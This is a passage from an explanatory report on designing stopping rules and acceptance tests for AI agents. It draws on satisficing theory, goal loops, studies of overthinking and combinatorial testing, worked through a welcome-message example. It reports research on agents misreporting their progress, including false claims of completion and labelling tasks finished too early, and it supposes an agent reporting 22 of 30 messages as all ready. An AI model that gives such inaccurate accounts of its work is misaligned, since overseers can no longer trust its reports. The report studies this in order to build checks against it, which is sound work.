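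In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book, one reader cited Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", meaning they accept an answer that is good enough and move on. Another wrote that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. Someone replied to the first point that natural selection produced human minds, but a person designing a mind from scratch could give it a single goal. That is fair as a claim about what somebody could build. The point about the electricity bill is harder to answer, but it relies on someone outside the agent cutting off its resources and doesn't give the agent a reason to stop.

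Current language-model agents don't closely resemble the agent in these arguments, which compares its expected score for stopping with its expected score for making another check. They produce each reply from their working text and the habits they acquired in training. They stop readily and sometimes too soon, as Gricha's runs and the telecom task showed. Early stopping would be rare if the slightest remaining doubt kept them working.

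The argument fits better when a second program surrounds the agent. Suppose the company writes an outer loop that sends the messages back to the agent until the evaluator reports that no fault could remain in any context. The agent stops after each round, and the outer loop starts it again. This loop has the two features that Bostrom's argument needs, because it ends only when no doubt remains and nothing in it checks whether another round is worth running. The work can continue forever without the agent or the evaluator wanting anything, because a person wrote a condition that can't be met and ordinary software keeps testing it.

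Outer loops are dangerous when they combine automatic restarts with a stopping condition that the work cannot meet. Other outer loops can end. Gricha's script stopped after a fixed number of rounds, and in GitHub's autopilot mode the model can end the run by declaring the task complete.

### When the request leaves something out

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of what models do when a request, like the welcome-message brief, lacks information they need. The paper takes mathematics problems with exactly one valid answer and removes a fact that the answer depends on. The ideal response is to briefly point out what is missing, then ask for it or decline to answer.

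The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The largest paired set contained 582 school-level word problems, each with one necessary number removed. Length in the table is the average number of tokens per response. The last column gives the share of incomplete problems on which the model identified the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing fact.

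| Model | Length, complete problem | Length, incomplete problem | Identified the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models generally wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing from the question, though o1-mini wrote only about 70% more. The extra length didn't reliably help them identify the gap. GPT-4o identified it more often than DeepSeek-R1, with a response one-sixteenth as long. Given only the question "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 spent several minutes and thousands of tokens before answering 2.

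The models' reasoning often included correct doubts about whether the question could be answered. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o check each reasoning step three times and took the majority verdict. On the incomplete word problems, 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses expressed doubt that the question was solvable, on average at about the second step. On 50 formulas with undefined variables, all of its responses expressed this doubt, but the model declined to answer only 6% of the formulas. After expressing doubt, the models returned to the question, guessed what the user might have meant, and questioned those guesses.

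An agent asked to write a welcome message may note on its first turn that the right greeting depends on the audience, and then start writing for every audience it can think of. Noticing that the audience is unspecified doesn't end the run unless the agent acts on it.

But these were single answers to mathematics problems from models of early 2025, and every response came to an end. The extra text was also closer to repetition than to expansion. When a premise was missing, DeepSeek-R1's working grew from about 21 steps to 54, and the steps in responses from another model, s1.1, resembled one another more closely. The models had no tools, whereas an agent could search the company's files for the missing fact, and that search might resolve the problem or reveal more work. A brief for a greeting also differs from a mathematics problem because it has many acceptable answers even when nothing is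 missing.

The result therefore applies best to how much an agent writes per turn. When the brief is incomplete, an agent built on a reasoning model may write several times as much per turn, which costs more whether or not it takes more turns. The evidence on the number of turns is thin and mixed. Nachkov and colleagues' agent sometimes gave up too early on ambiguous tasks, while the newer coding agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested often made changes where none were needed.

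Fan and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training that rewards correct answers but does too little to keep the working short. They didn't test that directly, but they did find that the habit spreads easily. After they trained a small ordinary model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the unsolvable formulas, its answers to the word problems became much longer, even when nothing was missing, and it declined the incomplete ones less often.

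## Replacing "perfect" with a test the work can pass

The company can repair the welcome-message brief by replacing "perfect" with acceptance tests, which are pass-or-fail checks on the output that are fixed before the run. Work on a message ends when it passes all of them, even though somebody could still write a better one.

### The first option that meets the standard

The economist Herbert Simon developed a theory of this way of stopping in the 1950s. Economists then usually modelled a decision-maker who compares every option and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people did, or could, make such calculations in situations of any complexity.

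In one of his examples, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner takes the first that is high enough. The owner needs only the offer in hand to apply this minimum, but would have to know how likely every future offer was in order to calculate the best possible minimum.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) traced the idea to this paper and another from 1956, and gave its lasting definition. A person decides how good an option has to be, then searches until they find one that good. He called this satisficing.

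An option with several qualities can have a separate standard for each. The company can set a maximum length and a minimum level of warmth, and accept any message that meets both. It then doesn't have to work out how many extra characters a warmer greeting is worth.

A standard can greatly shorten a search when nobody could examine every option. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 sequences. In his own rough trial on two test positions, he looked for a clearly winning position instead of the best move, and examined fewer than 100 sequences in each.

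A seller who takes the first acceptable offer may lose money, since $25,000 is better than $16,000. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research and found that satisficing typically does worse than calculating the best choice when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known. It can do better than more complicated strategies when nobody can list the possibilities, or when there are too many to compute. The possibilities for a greeting can't be listed, because nobody can write down every wording or predict how each user will react to it.

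Before an agent can use Simon's theory, the company needs to change it by keeping the standard fixed during the run. Simon observed that people's standards tend to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. An agent that adjusted its standard this way would never run out of work if it kept succeeding easily, and could call almost anything finished after failures. Simon also pointed out that it is possible that no option meets the standard, so the company has to state in the brief what happens then.

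### Turning the wish into checks

The company can write its tests in five steps.

1. Ask what the output is for. The welcome message goes to someone who has just opened an account, and its job is to get that person to the set-up page.
2. List the faults that would make it unusable. A useful question is whether the company would hold the message back because of the fault.
3. Turn each fault into a check with only two results, pass and fail.
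4. Set a threshold. Here every message has to pass every check, but someone sorting 10,000 old invoices might accept 1% in the wrong folder.
5. Mark everything else as optional.

| Fault | Check | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| A phone cuts the message off | It is under 120 characters with the name filled in | Program |
| It greets nobody, or greets "[NAME]" | A test message shows the user's name | Program |
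| The user can't get to the next step | The link opens the set-up page | Program |
| The user can't read it | It is in the language listed for that context | Program |
| It promises something the company doesn't offer | Every claim appears on a one-page fact sheet | Evaluator |

A joke that falls slightly flat in Portuguese isn't in the table, because the company would send the message anyway.

The checks are worth trying on one message known to be good and one known to be bad. A check that passes both is useless, and one that fails both will keep the agent rewriting until something else stops it. With the 1,440 contexts already cut to a list of 30, the rewritten brief might read as follows.

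> Write one welcome message for each of the 30 contexts in the attached list, to get someone who has just opened an account to the set-up page. A message is finished when it is under 120 characters, includes the user's name, links to the set-up page, is in the listed language and makes no claim that isn't in the attached fact sheet. Keep the first version that passes and do not revise it. Do not add contexts, alternative versions or other documents. List up to five further ideas at the end, without acting on them. If a message fails three times, leave it and report which check it failed. Stop when every message has either passed or failed three times.

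This version allows at most 90 drafts, three for each context. If the agent thinks of another context, such as users who have been away for a year, it can add a line to the list of ideas instead of writing another round of messages. The drawback for the company is that an agent following this brief will keep a dull message that passes, even if its next attempt would have been charming.

### Letting a loop apply the test

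The company could read each draft and send back the failures itself, or have software do it. Anthropic describes a goal-based loop for this purpose in its June 2026 guide to loops. The user gives Claude Code a condition with the command `/goal`. Each time the agent tries to stop, an evaluator model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it isn't met. The loop ends when the condition is met or the run reaches its turn limit.

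The guide's example is "get the homepage Lighthouse score to 90 or above, stop after 5 tries". Lighthouse is a Google tool that scores a web page from 0 to 100 on how quickly it loads and responds. The agent can run the tool and compare the score with 90. If the page is still at 84 after the fifth try, the run ends and the user knows how far it got.

Now suppose the user had asked the agent to continue "until it is perfect". The most generous reading is a score of 100. According to Chrome for Developers' *How Lighthouse calculates your overall Performance score*, 90 and above is "good", while 100 is extremely hard to reach and not expected. Going from 99 to 100 takes about as much improvement in the underlying measurements as going from 90 to 94. The user would be asking for the points that are hardest to gain, but the agent could at least recognise success.

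Without even that number, the evaluator has to decide what "perfect" means. According to Anthropic's documentation for `/goal`, it can return one of three verdicts: met, not yet met or impossible. It might accept the first decent page. It might also return "not yet met" with a reason, such as a heading that could be bolder, which the agent takes as guidance for its next turn. The evaluator would then be giving the agent new tasks. An "impossible" verdict ends the loop and records a failure, which is a useful safeguard but depends on the evaluator recognizing that the condition can never be satisfied.

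The evaluator also reads only the conversation and can't open files or run commands, so the condition has to be something the agent's own output can demonstrate. For the welcome messages, the company could write a small checking program and make the condition "the program's report shows 30 of 30 passed". Anthropic recommends naming one measurable end state, how the agent should prove it, and what must not change on the way. A clause such as "stop after 20 turns" can go into the condition too, but the evaluator judges it from the conversation, so it is weaker than a limit the runtime enforces.

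OpenAI has an equivalent command for its Codex agent. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends a goal "bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog", and says the agent should know what "done" means before it starts. In one of its sample goals, for improving prompts against a set of tests, the agent stops when it reaches the target score or when further changes would need guidance on product or policy. The welcome-message agent could likewise stop for guidance if it found that the fact sheet contradicted the website.

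Even a clear numeric target can be met by luck if the score varies between measurements. Lighthouse scores fluctuate with conditions such as network routing and the adverts on the page. Suppose a page has a one-in-five chance of scoring 90 on each measurement. An agent that measured it five times without changing anything would have a 67% chance of seeing at least one 90. Requiring three passing scores in a row would reduce the chance of a lucky pass to 0.8% for each set of three.

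### Numbers that make the work grow

A clear test can still lead the agent to produce more of the wrong thing, as a target number of automated tests would have done in Gricha's experiment.

Simon found the human version of this problem in 1934–35 while studying playgrounds in Milwaukee. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together and agreed on their purpose, but argued constantly about money. The managers on each side couldn't measure how much an extra dollar for maintenance or supervision would improve a playground. The public works manager therefore judged spending by the state of the grounds, and the recreation manager judged it by children's play under adult guidance. Simon concluded that when people can't connect a goal to particular actions, they judge their decisions by a smaller goal that they can connect to those actions. He later listed measurable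 subgoals among the standard ways to make a hard decision manageable. However, which subgoal people choose depends on their experience and sometimes on their self-interest.

The company might decide that a helpful welcome message mentions useful features, and ask the agent to mention as many as possible. The agent adds features until it reaches the 120-character limit, then proposes a second message for the next day and then a third, because nobody limited the number of messages. A quota has a similar effect, since an agent told to find at least 20 problems in a text with only six has to invent the other 14 or disobey.

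It helps to ask what an agent with unlimited time would do to raise the number. If the answer is something the company doesn't want, the number needs a ceiling or a different measure. A task like "mention one feature from this list" can't grow, and "a score of 90 or above" removes any reason to work for the last ten points. But the measure itself can still be flawed. Walton points out in *My Challenge to the Web Performance Community* that even a Lighthouse score of 100 doesn't guarantee that a site has no real-world performance problems.

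Osmani (2026), a software engineer who runs five to ten agents a day, gives a more elaborate goal in *Practical Loop Engineering*. It requires a Lighthouse score of at least 92 and a main-content loading time under 1.8 seconds, without changes to certain parts of the code that other programs rely on. Every turn must improve at least one reported measurement, and the agent must give up after two turns in a row without improvement. When measurements fluctuate, at least one will often improve by chance, so the two-turn rule could let a stalled run continue. The goal also ends after ten turns, which limits how long that can last.

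### When the test is a matter of taste

No program can decide whether a greeting sounds friendly. Osmani says a goal like "keep going until this UI design is good" won't work because it leaves open who judges the design and how. He considers tasks that depend on taste a poor fit for loops. The company can still use an agent for such work if a person makes the final judgement and the brief limits how often the agent can ask for it.

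A reference example is the easiest aid to provide. The company picks one greeting it already likes and tells the agent to match its tone. OpenAI suggests something similar for games and prototypes, which can count as done when they build, launch and match a reference the user supplies. The agent may copy the example too closely, so the company should specify in the brief which qualities to match. These might include the greeting's informality and short sentences, but not its joke about the weather.

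A rubric puts the judgement into words. It is a short list of questions with a description of what earns each score.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it sound like a person? | Reads like a system notice | Polite, but any company could have sent it | Would fit beside the reference greeting |
| Is the next step clear? | The reader has to hunt for it | Clear on a second reading | Clear at once |

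The company might accept any message that scores at least 3 out of 4 with no zeros. The pass mark is below the maximum for the same reason that a Lighthouse goal should be below 100. Scoring still involves taste, because two readers can disagree about what sounds like a person, but the rubric narrows their disagreement.

The brief should name one person to settle the disagreement, such as the head of customer support. For six languages, it may need one reader for each. "The marketing team" is a worse choice because every member can add a preference and nobody has the authority to declare the work finished.

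That person has to look at the work itself. Osmani once asked an agent to study competing products and prepare changes that would fill gaps in his own. He read the research but didn't look closely at the changes, and almost submitted some of them. When he did look, he found they would have made the product much more complicated for little gain. He writes that he had come close to delegating the judgement along with the task.

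Reviewers can make a task grow just as agents can, so the number of review rounds needs a limit. If the limit is two, the reader sees all the messages in a language at once in the first round and lists every objection. The agent revises only the messages the reader objected to. In the second round, the reader checks the revisions and chooses between the old and new versions. A new objection counts only if the fault would make the message unusable, and anything else goes on the list of ideas. The company may miss a good late suggestion, but it will be able to finish the review and send the messages.

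### Checking a claim that the work is finished

Good tests also protect against stopping too soon. An agent may write only 22 of 30 messages and report that all are ready. If the loop's evaluator reads only the conversation, that false report could end the run.

Wang and colleagues, who recorded the telecom run that stopped too early, tested how well models report their own progress. They used an existing benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer, and also required the agent to end every message to the customer with a label for the stage of the task: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. To find the correct label, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and checked its state. The replay couldn't distinguish "still gathering information" from "ready to act", so they accepted either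 label before the agent had acted.

Four of the eleven models that ran the full telecom set usually left out the label. Several others were reliable at one stage but poor at another. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

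GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra broke the rules by wrapping their labels in extra formatting. The figures for both models are their scores after Wang and colleagues removed it.

Among the five models that did worst partway through, 82 to 90% of the wrong labels there named a step the agent had already left, and the rest marked the task completed too early. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were much better partway through but labelled only 48 to 64% of completed tasks correctly, and all of their errors at completion named an earlier stage. If an outer loop restarted the agent whenever it labelled a task unfinished, these models would often go back to finished work. The models may have interpreted the label differently, though. Some tasks ended correctly with a transfer to a human, and a model could reasonably not label the customer's problem completed then.

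In a second test, Wang and colleagues scripted 12 scheduling and customer-support scenarios so that every model faced the same situations. Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported far more reliably after the task was over than before it ended. In many of the failures, the model made no report or called a tool instead. Reminders improved reporting by at most 9.3 percentage points. In a further variation, the models lost a tool they needed and learned that another system would handle the remaining step. The task was just as unfinished as before, but false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%.

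A loop that depends on such reports can also stop at the wrong time. Across eight models, agents that had to report their stage with a marker had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower than agents whose runs ended when they stopped calling tools. Of the runs that required markers, 22.7% ended because a marker was missing and 1.6% ended because the agent claimed completion too early. The two groups had different instructions, so the marker rule may not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a progress report against the state of the task wherever a program can read that state independently.

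A stricter method, which Liu (2026) calls Evidence-Carrying Termination in *When May an Agent Stop?*, requires the agent to prove that it has finished. Before the run, someone lists the answers the task requires and the kind of evidence each one needs. While the agent works, the system records the result of every tool call. To stop, the agent must submit a certificate that links each answer to particular records and names the calculation that produced it. An ordinary program then checks that no answer is missing, that the records exist and concern the right subject and dates, and that repeating the calculation gives the same value. If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and continues working.

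In a hypothetical case, an agent asked for March sales in Spain might add up the right column but for February. The total would look plausible to a model reading the report, but the program would reject it because the dates don't match.

Liu compared the method with an existing controller that uses a critic to decide whether the agent may stop, and with an AI critic that reads the full log. Liu tested all three on 24 small data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. Each task had two versions, one that started with all the evidence in place and one that started with some evidence missing that the agent could still recover. Liu ran each version three times. The main analysis excludes two tasks that tested a separate weakness, which leaves 66 runs for each starting point.

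| Method | Stopped without support, evidence missing | Completed with support, all runs | Refused to stop, evidence complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 92 of 132 | 0 of 66 |
| AI critic with full log | 18 of 66 | 64 of 132 | 21 of 66 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 | 0 of 66 |

The certificate eliminated unsupported stops in these runs without reducing the number of tasks completed. The difference between 97 and 92 completed tasks is too small to show that the certificate increases completion. It added an average of 0.9 turns, about 4,650 tokens and a quarter of a cent to each run compared with the controller. In 35 of the 132 runs, the agent still failed to reach a supported answer within its budget of four decisions and three extra tool calls.

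Liu generated all the tasks artificially and designed most of the faults to match the requirements that the certificate checks, which favours the method and doesn't show how it would handle mistakes nobody anticipated. All the runs used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind the current leaders, and no independent group has reported repeating the study. A valid certificate shows only that the recorded evidence supports the answer. If the records are wrong, or someone left a requirement off the list, the program will approve a wrong or incomplete result.

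The welcome-message company could apply the principle without building the whole system. The agent would submit a table listing the message file for each of the 30 contexts, and a program would open the files and run the checks itself. If only 22 files existed, the program would reject the agent's claim. It couldn't check whether a greeting was warm, because that takes judgement and the method can only repeat calculations.

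### Asking twice before reporting a fault

The AI critic in Liu's study did not stop in 21 of 66 runs in which the evidence was already complete. The fact-sheet check on the 30 messages also depends on a model's judgement, so it can raise false alarms, unlike a program that counts characters.

With a 2% false-alarm rate and independent errors, the chance that 30 flawless messages all pass is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The company can raise this by having a second evaluator check every reported fault and sending a message back only if both evaluators find it. A flawless message then fails only when both are wrong, which happens 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, so the chance that all 30 pass rises to 0.9996^30, or about 99%. The second evaluator checks only flagged messages, so 30 flawless messages require 0.6 extra checks on average.

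This helps only to the extent that the two evaluators make different mistakes. If the second repeats every false alarm, the chance of a clean pass stays at 55%. If it repeats half of them, a good message fails 1% of the time and the chance rises to about 74%. Two runs of the same model with the same instructions are likely to share errors.

Anthropic's guide recommends a reviewer that hasn't been given the main agent's reasoning, because such a reviewer is less biased. For the same reason, the second evaluator should get the message and the fact sheet but not the first verdict. Using a different model for the second evaluator may also help, and a person could settle the few cases that remain.

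The second check also lets more real faults through. If each evaluator independently catches 90% of them, both will catch only 81%, so the share missed rises from 10% to 19%. That may be acceptable if it avoids needless rewrites of a greeting. If even one evaluator reports a false promise about a refund, the company may prefer to hold the message until a person has read it.

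## Cutting "all contexts" down to a list that can be checked

The rewritten brief came with a list of 30 contexts. Someone at the company has to cut the original 1,440 to these 30 before the run, because an agent that writes its own list can keep adding to it. All figures for the welcome message are again invented or calculated from the invented brief.

### Five steps from 1,440 to 30

1. List the dimensions on which contexts differ, with their values. The company has six languages, five types of customer (private customers, students, sole traders, small companies and large companies), four channels (email, text message, push notification and a banner inside the app), four screen sizes and three tones.
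2. Drop the dimensions that don't change the output. A message under 120 characters fits every screen, so screen size can go. Tone is the company's own choice, not a circumstance of the user, so the company picks the friendly one. This leaves 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 contexts.
3. Merge values that need the same treatment. Students can get the same message as private customers, and sole traders the same as small companies. Emails and text messages have to name the app, while push notifications and banners already appear under its name, so four channels become two groups. This leaves 6 × 3 × 2 = 36.
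4. Rank the rest by how often people use them and what a failure would cost, then cut from the bottom. The company cuts the six contexts for large companies in the three languages where it has almost no such customers, which leaves 30.
5. Write down what the list excludes and what those users get instead. Here, large companies in those three languages receive the small-company message in their own language.

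Dropping and merging remove 1,404 contexts, and no user gets a worse message as long as the reasoning behind each cut is right. Software testers call a merged group an equivalence class. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) explains the assumption that if a program handles one value in the class correctly, it will handle the others correctly too. The company can test this by reading one finished message as each member of the group would. For example, if the student message has to mention a discount, students need their own group.

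Four of the 36 contexts show why ranking them requires both numbers. Harm is measured in points, where 1 is a slightly awkward greeting and 100 is a false promise to a customer with a large contract.

| Context | Users a year | Cost of a bad message | Users × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, individual, email or text message | 48,000 | 1 | 48,000 |
| German, large company, email or text message | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
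| Italian, individual, push or banner | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Italian, large company, push or banner | 2 | 100 | 200 |

If the company ranked messages by usage alone, the German message for large companies would fall below the Italian one for individuals, although a mistake in the German one could do ten times as much damage. The points are guesses, but the company only needs a rough order and a cutoff, which depends mostly on how many messages its reviewers have time to read.

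The default matters because it covers contexts nobody thought of. If, under the brief, anyone whose context isn't listed gets the nearest listed message in their language, or the English one if there is none, a user who returns after a year already has a message. The agent can note the case as an idea without writing a new message for it.

### One template or many variants

Thirty contexts may need fewer than thirty separately written texts, because one template can cover several. A template is a text with slots that a program fills with details such as the user's name or the link to the set-up page.

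Before any merging, five types of customer and four channels would require 20 texts in each language. A template with one slot for the customer type and one for the channel needs one frame, five customer phrases and four channel phrases, or ten pieces. A sixth type of customer would add one phrase instead of four texts.

A template works when the contents of a slot can change without affecting the words around it. This is usually true of names, links and product names. German needs two variants, because switching between formal and informal "you" also changes verbs and possessives. A separate variant also makes sense when the message has a different purpose, such as when a large company's administrator has already set up the account and the user has nothing left to do. A quick way to decide is to fill each slot with its longest and most awkward value and read the result. If another word has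 to change, the company should write a variant.

Templates reduce the writing, but not the number of finished messages that can go wrong. The German phrase for large companies and the phrase that names the app in a text message may each fit within 120 characters, while a message containing both runs to 131. The company therefore has to check combinations of phrases.

### Checking every pair

Suppose the company keeps all five dimensions and has a program fill a template for any of the 1,440 contexts. Checking every result would be slow, especially if a person has to read them. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a shorter way that uses a covering array, which is a set of cases in which every pair of values appears together at least once.

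The guide's smallest example has three on-off switches, which allow eight settings. Four tests cover every pair: all three off, and the three ways to have exactly two on. For any two switches, those four tests include off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on. In a larger example, an application has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database, and ten tests cover every pair.

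The welcome message has 191 pairs of values, such as "German and text message" or "student and small screen", and each case covers ten of them. The company needs at least 6 × 5 = 30 cases, because there are 30 pairs of language and customer type and each case can contain only one. Thirty cases are also enough to cover all 191 pairs. These are the ten cases for two of the languages.

| Language | Customer | Channel | Screen | Tone |
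|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Private | Email | Small | Friendly |
| English | Student | Push | Large | Friendly |
| English | Sole trader | Text message | Small | Formal |
| English | Small company | Banner | Medium | Formal |
| English | Large company | Email | Very large | Playful |
| German | Private | Push | Medium | Formal |
| German | Student | Text message | Very large | Formal |
| German | Sole trader | Banner | Small | Playful |
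| German | Small company | Email | Large | Friendly |
| German | Large company | Email | Small | Friendly |

Each language appears with every customer type, channel, screen size and tone. The other 20 cases cover the remaining languages in the same way and add pairs missing from these ten, such as a large company and a text message.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) used a similar construction to test AI models that answer questions about images. The construction starts from a known array of 25 rows for dimensions with five values each. Where a dimension has fewer values, the surplus labels repeat existing ones, so the fifth "channel" is email again. The sixth language then needs five more rows. Most people would use a program instead, such as NIST's free ACTS.

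Adding dimensions requires few extra tests. According to the NIST guide, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, but steeply with the number of values in each. With ten more yes-or-no distinctions, a well-chosen set of 30 cases could still cover every pair.

Some combinations can't occur. In the guide's example, text in a word processor can't be both subscript and superscript. The person building the array has to enter such rules in the program before generating the array, because deleting an impossible case afterwards also deletes the other pairs it covered.

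The 30 cases can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values combine. For example, a message might be too long only when it is in German, for a large company and sent by text. The 30 cases include 30 of the 120 combinations of language, customer and channel, so they have a one-in-four chance of including that one. Covering every combination takes at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 cases.

### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

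Checking pairs of values is worthwhile only if most failures depend on one or two values. NIST researchers began studying this in 1999 by reading failure reports and counting how many conditions each failure needed. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, that failure needs two conditions. The table gives the cumulative share of failures by number of conditions, as compiled in the NIST guide.

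| Software | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Up to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA science database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% |

No failure in these records needed more than six factors, and between 62% and 97% of the failures needed only one or two. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei conclude that checking pairs gives reasonable results cheaply but may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, which is too many for critical systems. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance, but doesn't guarantee that this will find every defect.

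The NASA figures come from 329 error reports on only one system. The medical figures cover only 109 of 342 recalls, because the other 233 reports lacked the detail needed to count the conditions. If complicated failures are harder to describe, the excluded reports may contain more of them. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found signs that bugs that are hard to reproduce do involve more factors (*The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures*).

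Applying the finding to a greeting raises more serious problems. The NIST method needs a known correct result for each case. A program can count a greeting's characters, but nobody can look up how warm it should be. A covering array also combines only the values it is given, so it can miss failures in text and design caused by something that isn't on any list, such as a pun that is rude in Portuguese or a colour that suggests mourning to some readers.

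Output that varies from run to run weakens the guarantee further. Suppose an agent writes a new message for each user, and the pair "German and student" produces a fault in one message out of five. The array contains that pair once, so the check has an 80% chance of missing the fault. This problem doesn't arise if the company approves 30 texts and stores them, since the stored text won't change.

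Wan and Wang tested pairs of changes on four small open models, damaging both the photograph and the wording in questions about photographs. One model correctly answered "Black" when the photo was slightly blurred and again when the question contained a misread letter, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made. For the two strongest models, 26 to 29% of the questions answered correctly under each change alone failed under at least one of 400 combinations, although fewer than 0.6% of those combined tests failed.

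They then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations to test on each question. The figures are the share of vulnerable questions each method found, across the four models.

| Method | Vulnerable questions found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 40–46% |
| Covering arrays for pairs | 51–57% |
| Strongest damage first | 61–68% |
| Combinations that had most often broken other models | 66–80% |

The arrays did better than random choice but worse than simply starting with the worst damage. Wan and Wang explain that the failures depended on particular combinations of all four factors, which were the type and strength of damage to the image and to the text. Although the models ran on settings that suppress randomness, only about 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers repeated the tests.

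*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging about small combinations. It tested models on five tasks of sorting images or text into categories, with one or two changes to the input at a time, and used the results to predict accuracy under three and four changes with an average error below 7%. The two studies' findings are compatible, because a model's average accuracy can be predictable even when the particular questions it gets wrong are not. The company needs to know which messages are bad, so Wan and Wang's result is closer to its problem, though neither study tested written messages.

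For the welcome messages, I expect a mixed list to work better than an array alone, but the report's evidence comes from other tasks.

The company could run the 30 cases and add the combinations it has most reason to worry about, such as its wordiest language on the smallest screen, or any that went wrong in an earlier campaign.

### When to stop looking for new kinds of fault

Checks can keep turning up new problems, so the company also needs a rule for when to stop checking. It can base one on the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next check reveals a new kind of fault is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of checks.

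Suppose 60 checks find seven messages that are too long, four with the wrong form of "you", and three other kinds of fault that appear once each. The estimated chance that the next check finds a new kind of fault is 3/60, or 5%, so finding one should take about 20 more checks. This works because any one of the 60 checks, had it come last, would have found a new kind only if no other check had found the same kind. That is true of three of the 60.

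Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to find faults. He compares this to an ecologist catching insects in a rainforest, where seeing many species only once suggests that many more remain unseen. In one trial on an image-reading program, he counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which put the chance that the next input would find a new path at about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the chance was below 1 in a million, and the fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach. Running it for six more days added about two percentage points.

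Böhme found that a more obvious rule, stopping after a long time without a discovery, is unreliable because the time since the last new path could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

The estimate depends on what counts as one kind of fault. If every overlong message is its own kind, nearly every kind appears only once and the search never ends. If all faults count as "bad text", no kind appears only once after the second fault. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), software grouped the failures of an in-car assistant, and a BMW specialist reviewed the groups and merged related ones into six types. Before checking the greeting, the company could decide to count two faults as the same kind if the same repair would fix both.

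The estimate is also unreliable when the sample is small. With only three kinds of fault seen once, the true chance could easily be double the estimate. Sixty checks without a fault would give an estimate of zero, but a fault affecting 5% of messages has a 4.6% chance of not appearing in any of them. A workable rule is to make at least 60 checks, then stop when the estimate is 5% or lower, or after 120 checks at most.

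### Why the agent shouldn't choose the cases

The estimate assumes that every check is an independent random draw from the same set of cases. The covering array breaks this assumption because its cases are chosen to differ from one another, so the company should run the array first and draw the 60 random checks separately. Repairing messages between checks also breaks the assumption, because the later checks then sample a different set of messages.

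An agent that picks its own cases can badly distort the estimate of remaining risk. If it keeps checking English emails, it will soon have seen each of their faults several times, and the estimate will fall towards zero while the German text messages remain unchecked. An agent that uses its earlier finds to choose new cases causes a subtler problem. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied fuzzers that choose inputs this way and found that the usual estimates substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusted them might stop when the search needed to be orders of magnitude longer. This is a significant correction to Böhme's 2018 trials, which had suggested that the estimate coped fairly well with such fuzzers.

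The estimate can also be too high when faults occur together. If one garbled message contains all three of the faults seen once, the simple formula still gives 3/60. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, instead count the checks that contain at least one such fault, which gives 1/60, or 1.7%. In their tests on eight programs, a tester who waited for the simple formula's estimate to fall below a threshold wasted about seven times as much testing time.

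The company can avoid most of the distortion by having a program draw 60 users at random from last year's sign-ups and check the message each would have received. If two users share a context, the result counts twice. The 5% is then the approximate chance that the next user drawn would reveal a kind of fault nobody has seen. This estimate applies only to people like those in the sign-up records, so it doesn't cover a language or type of customer the company has never served.

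## Deciding when one more variant is not worth making

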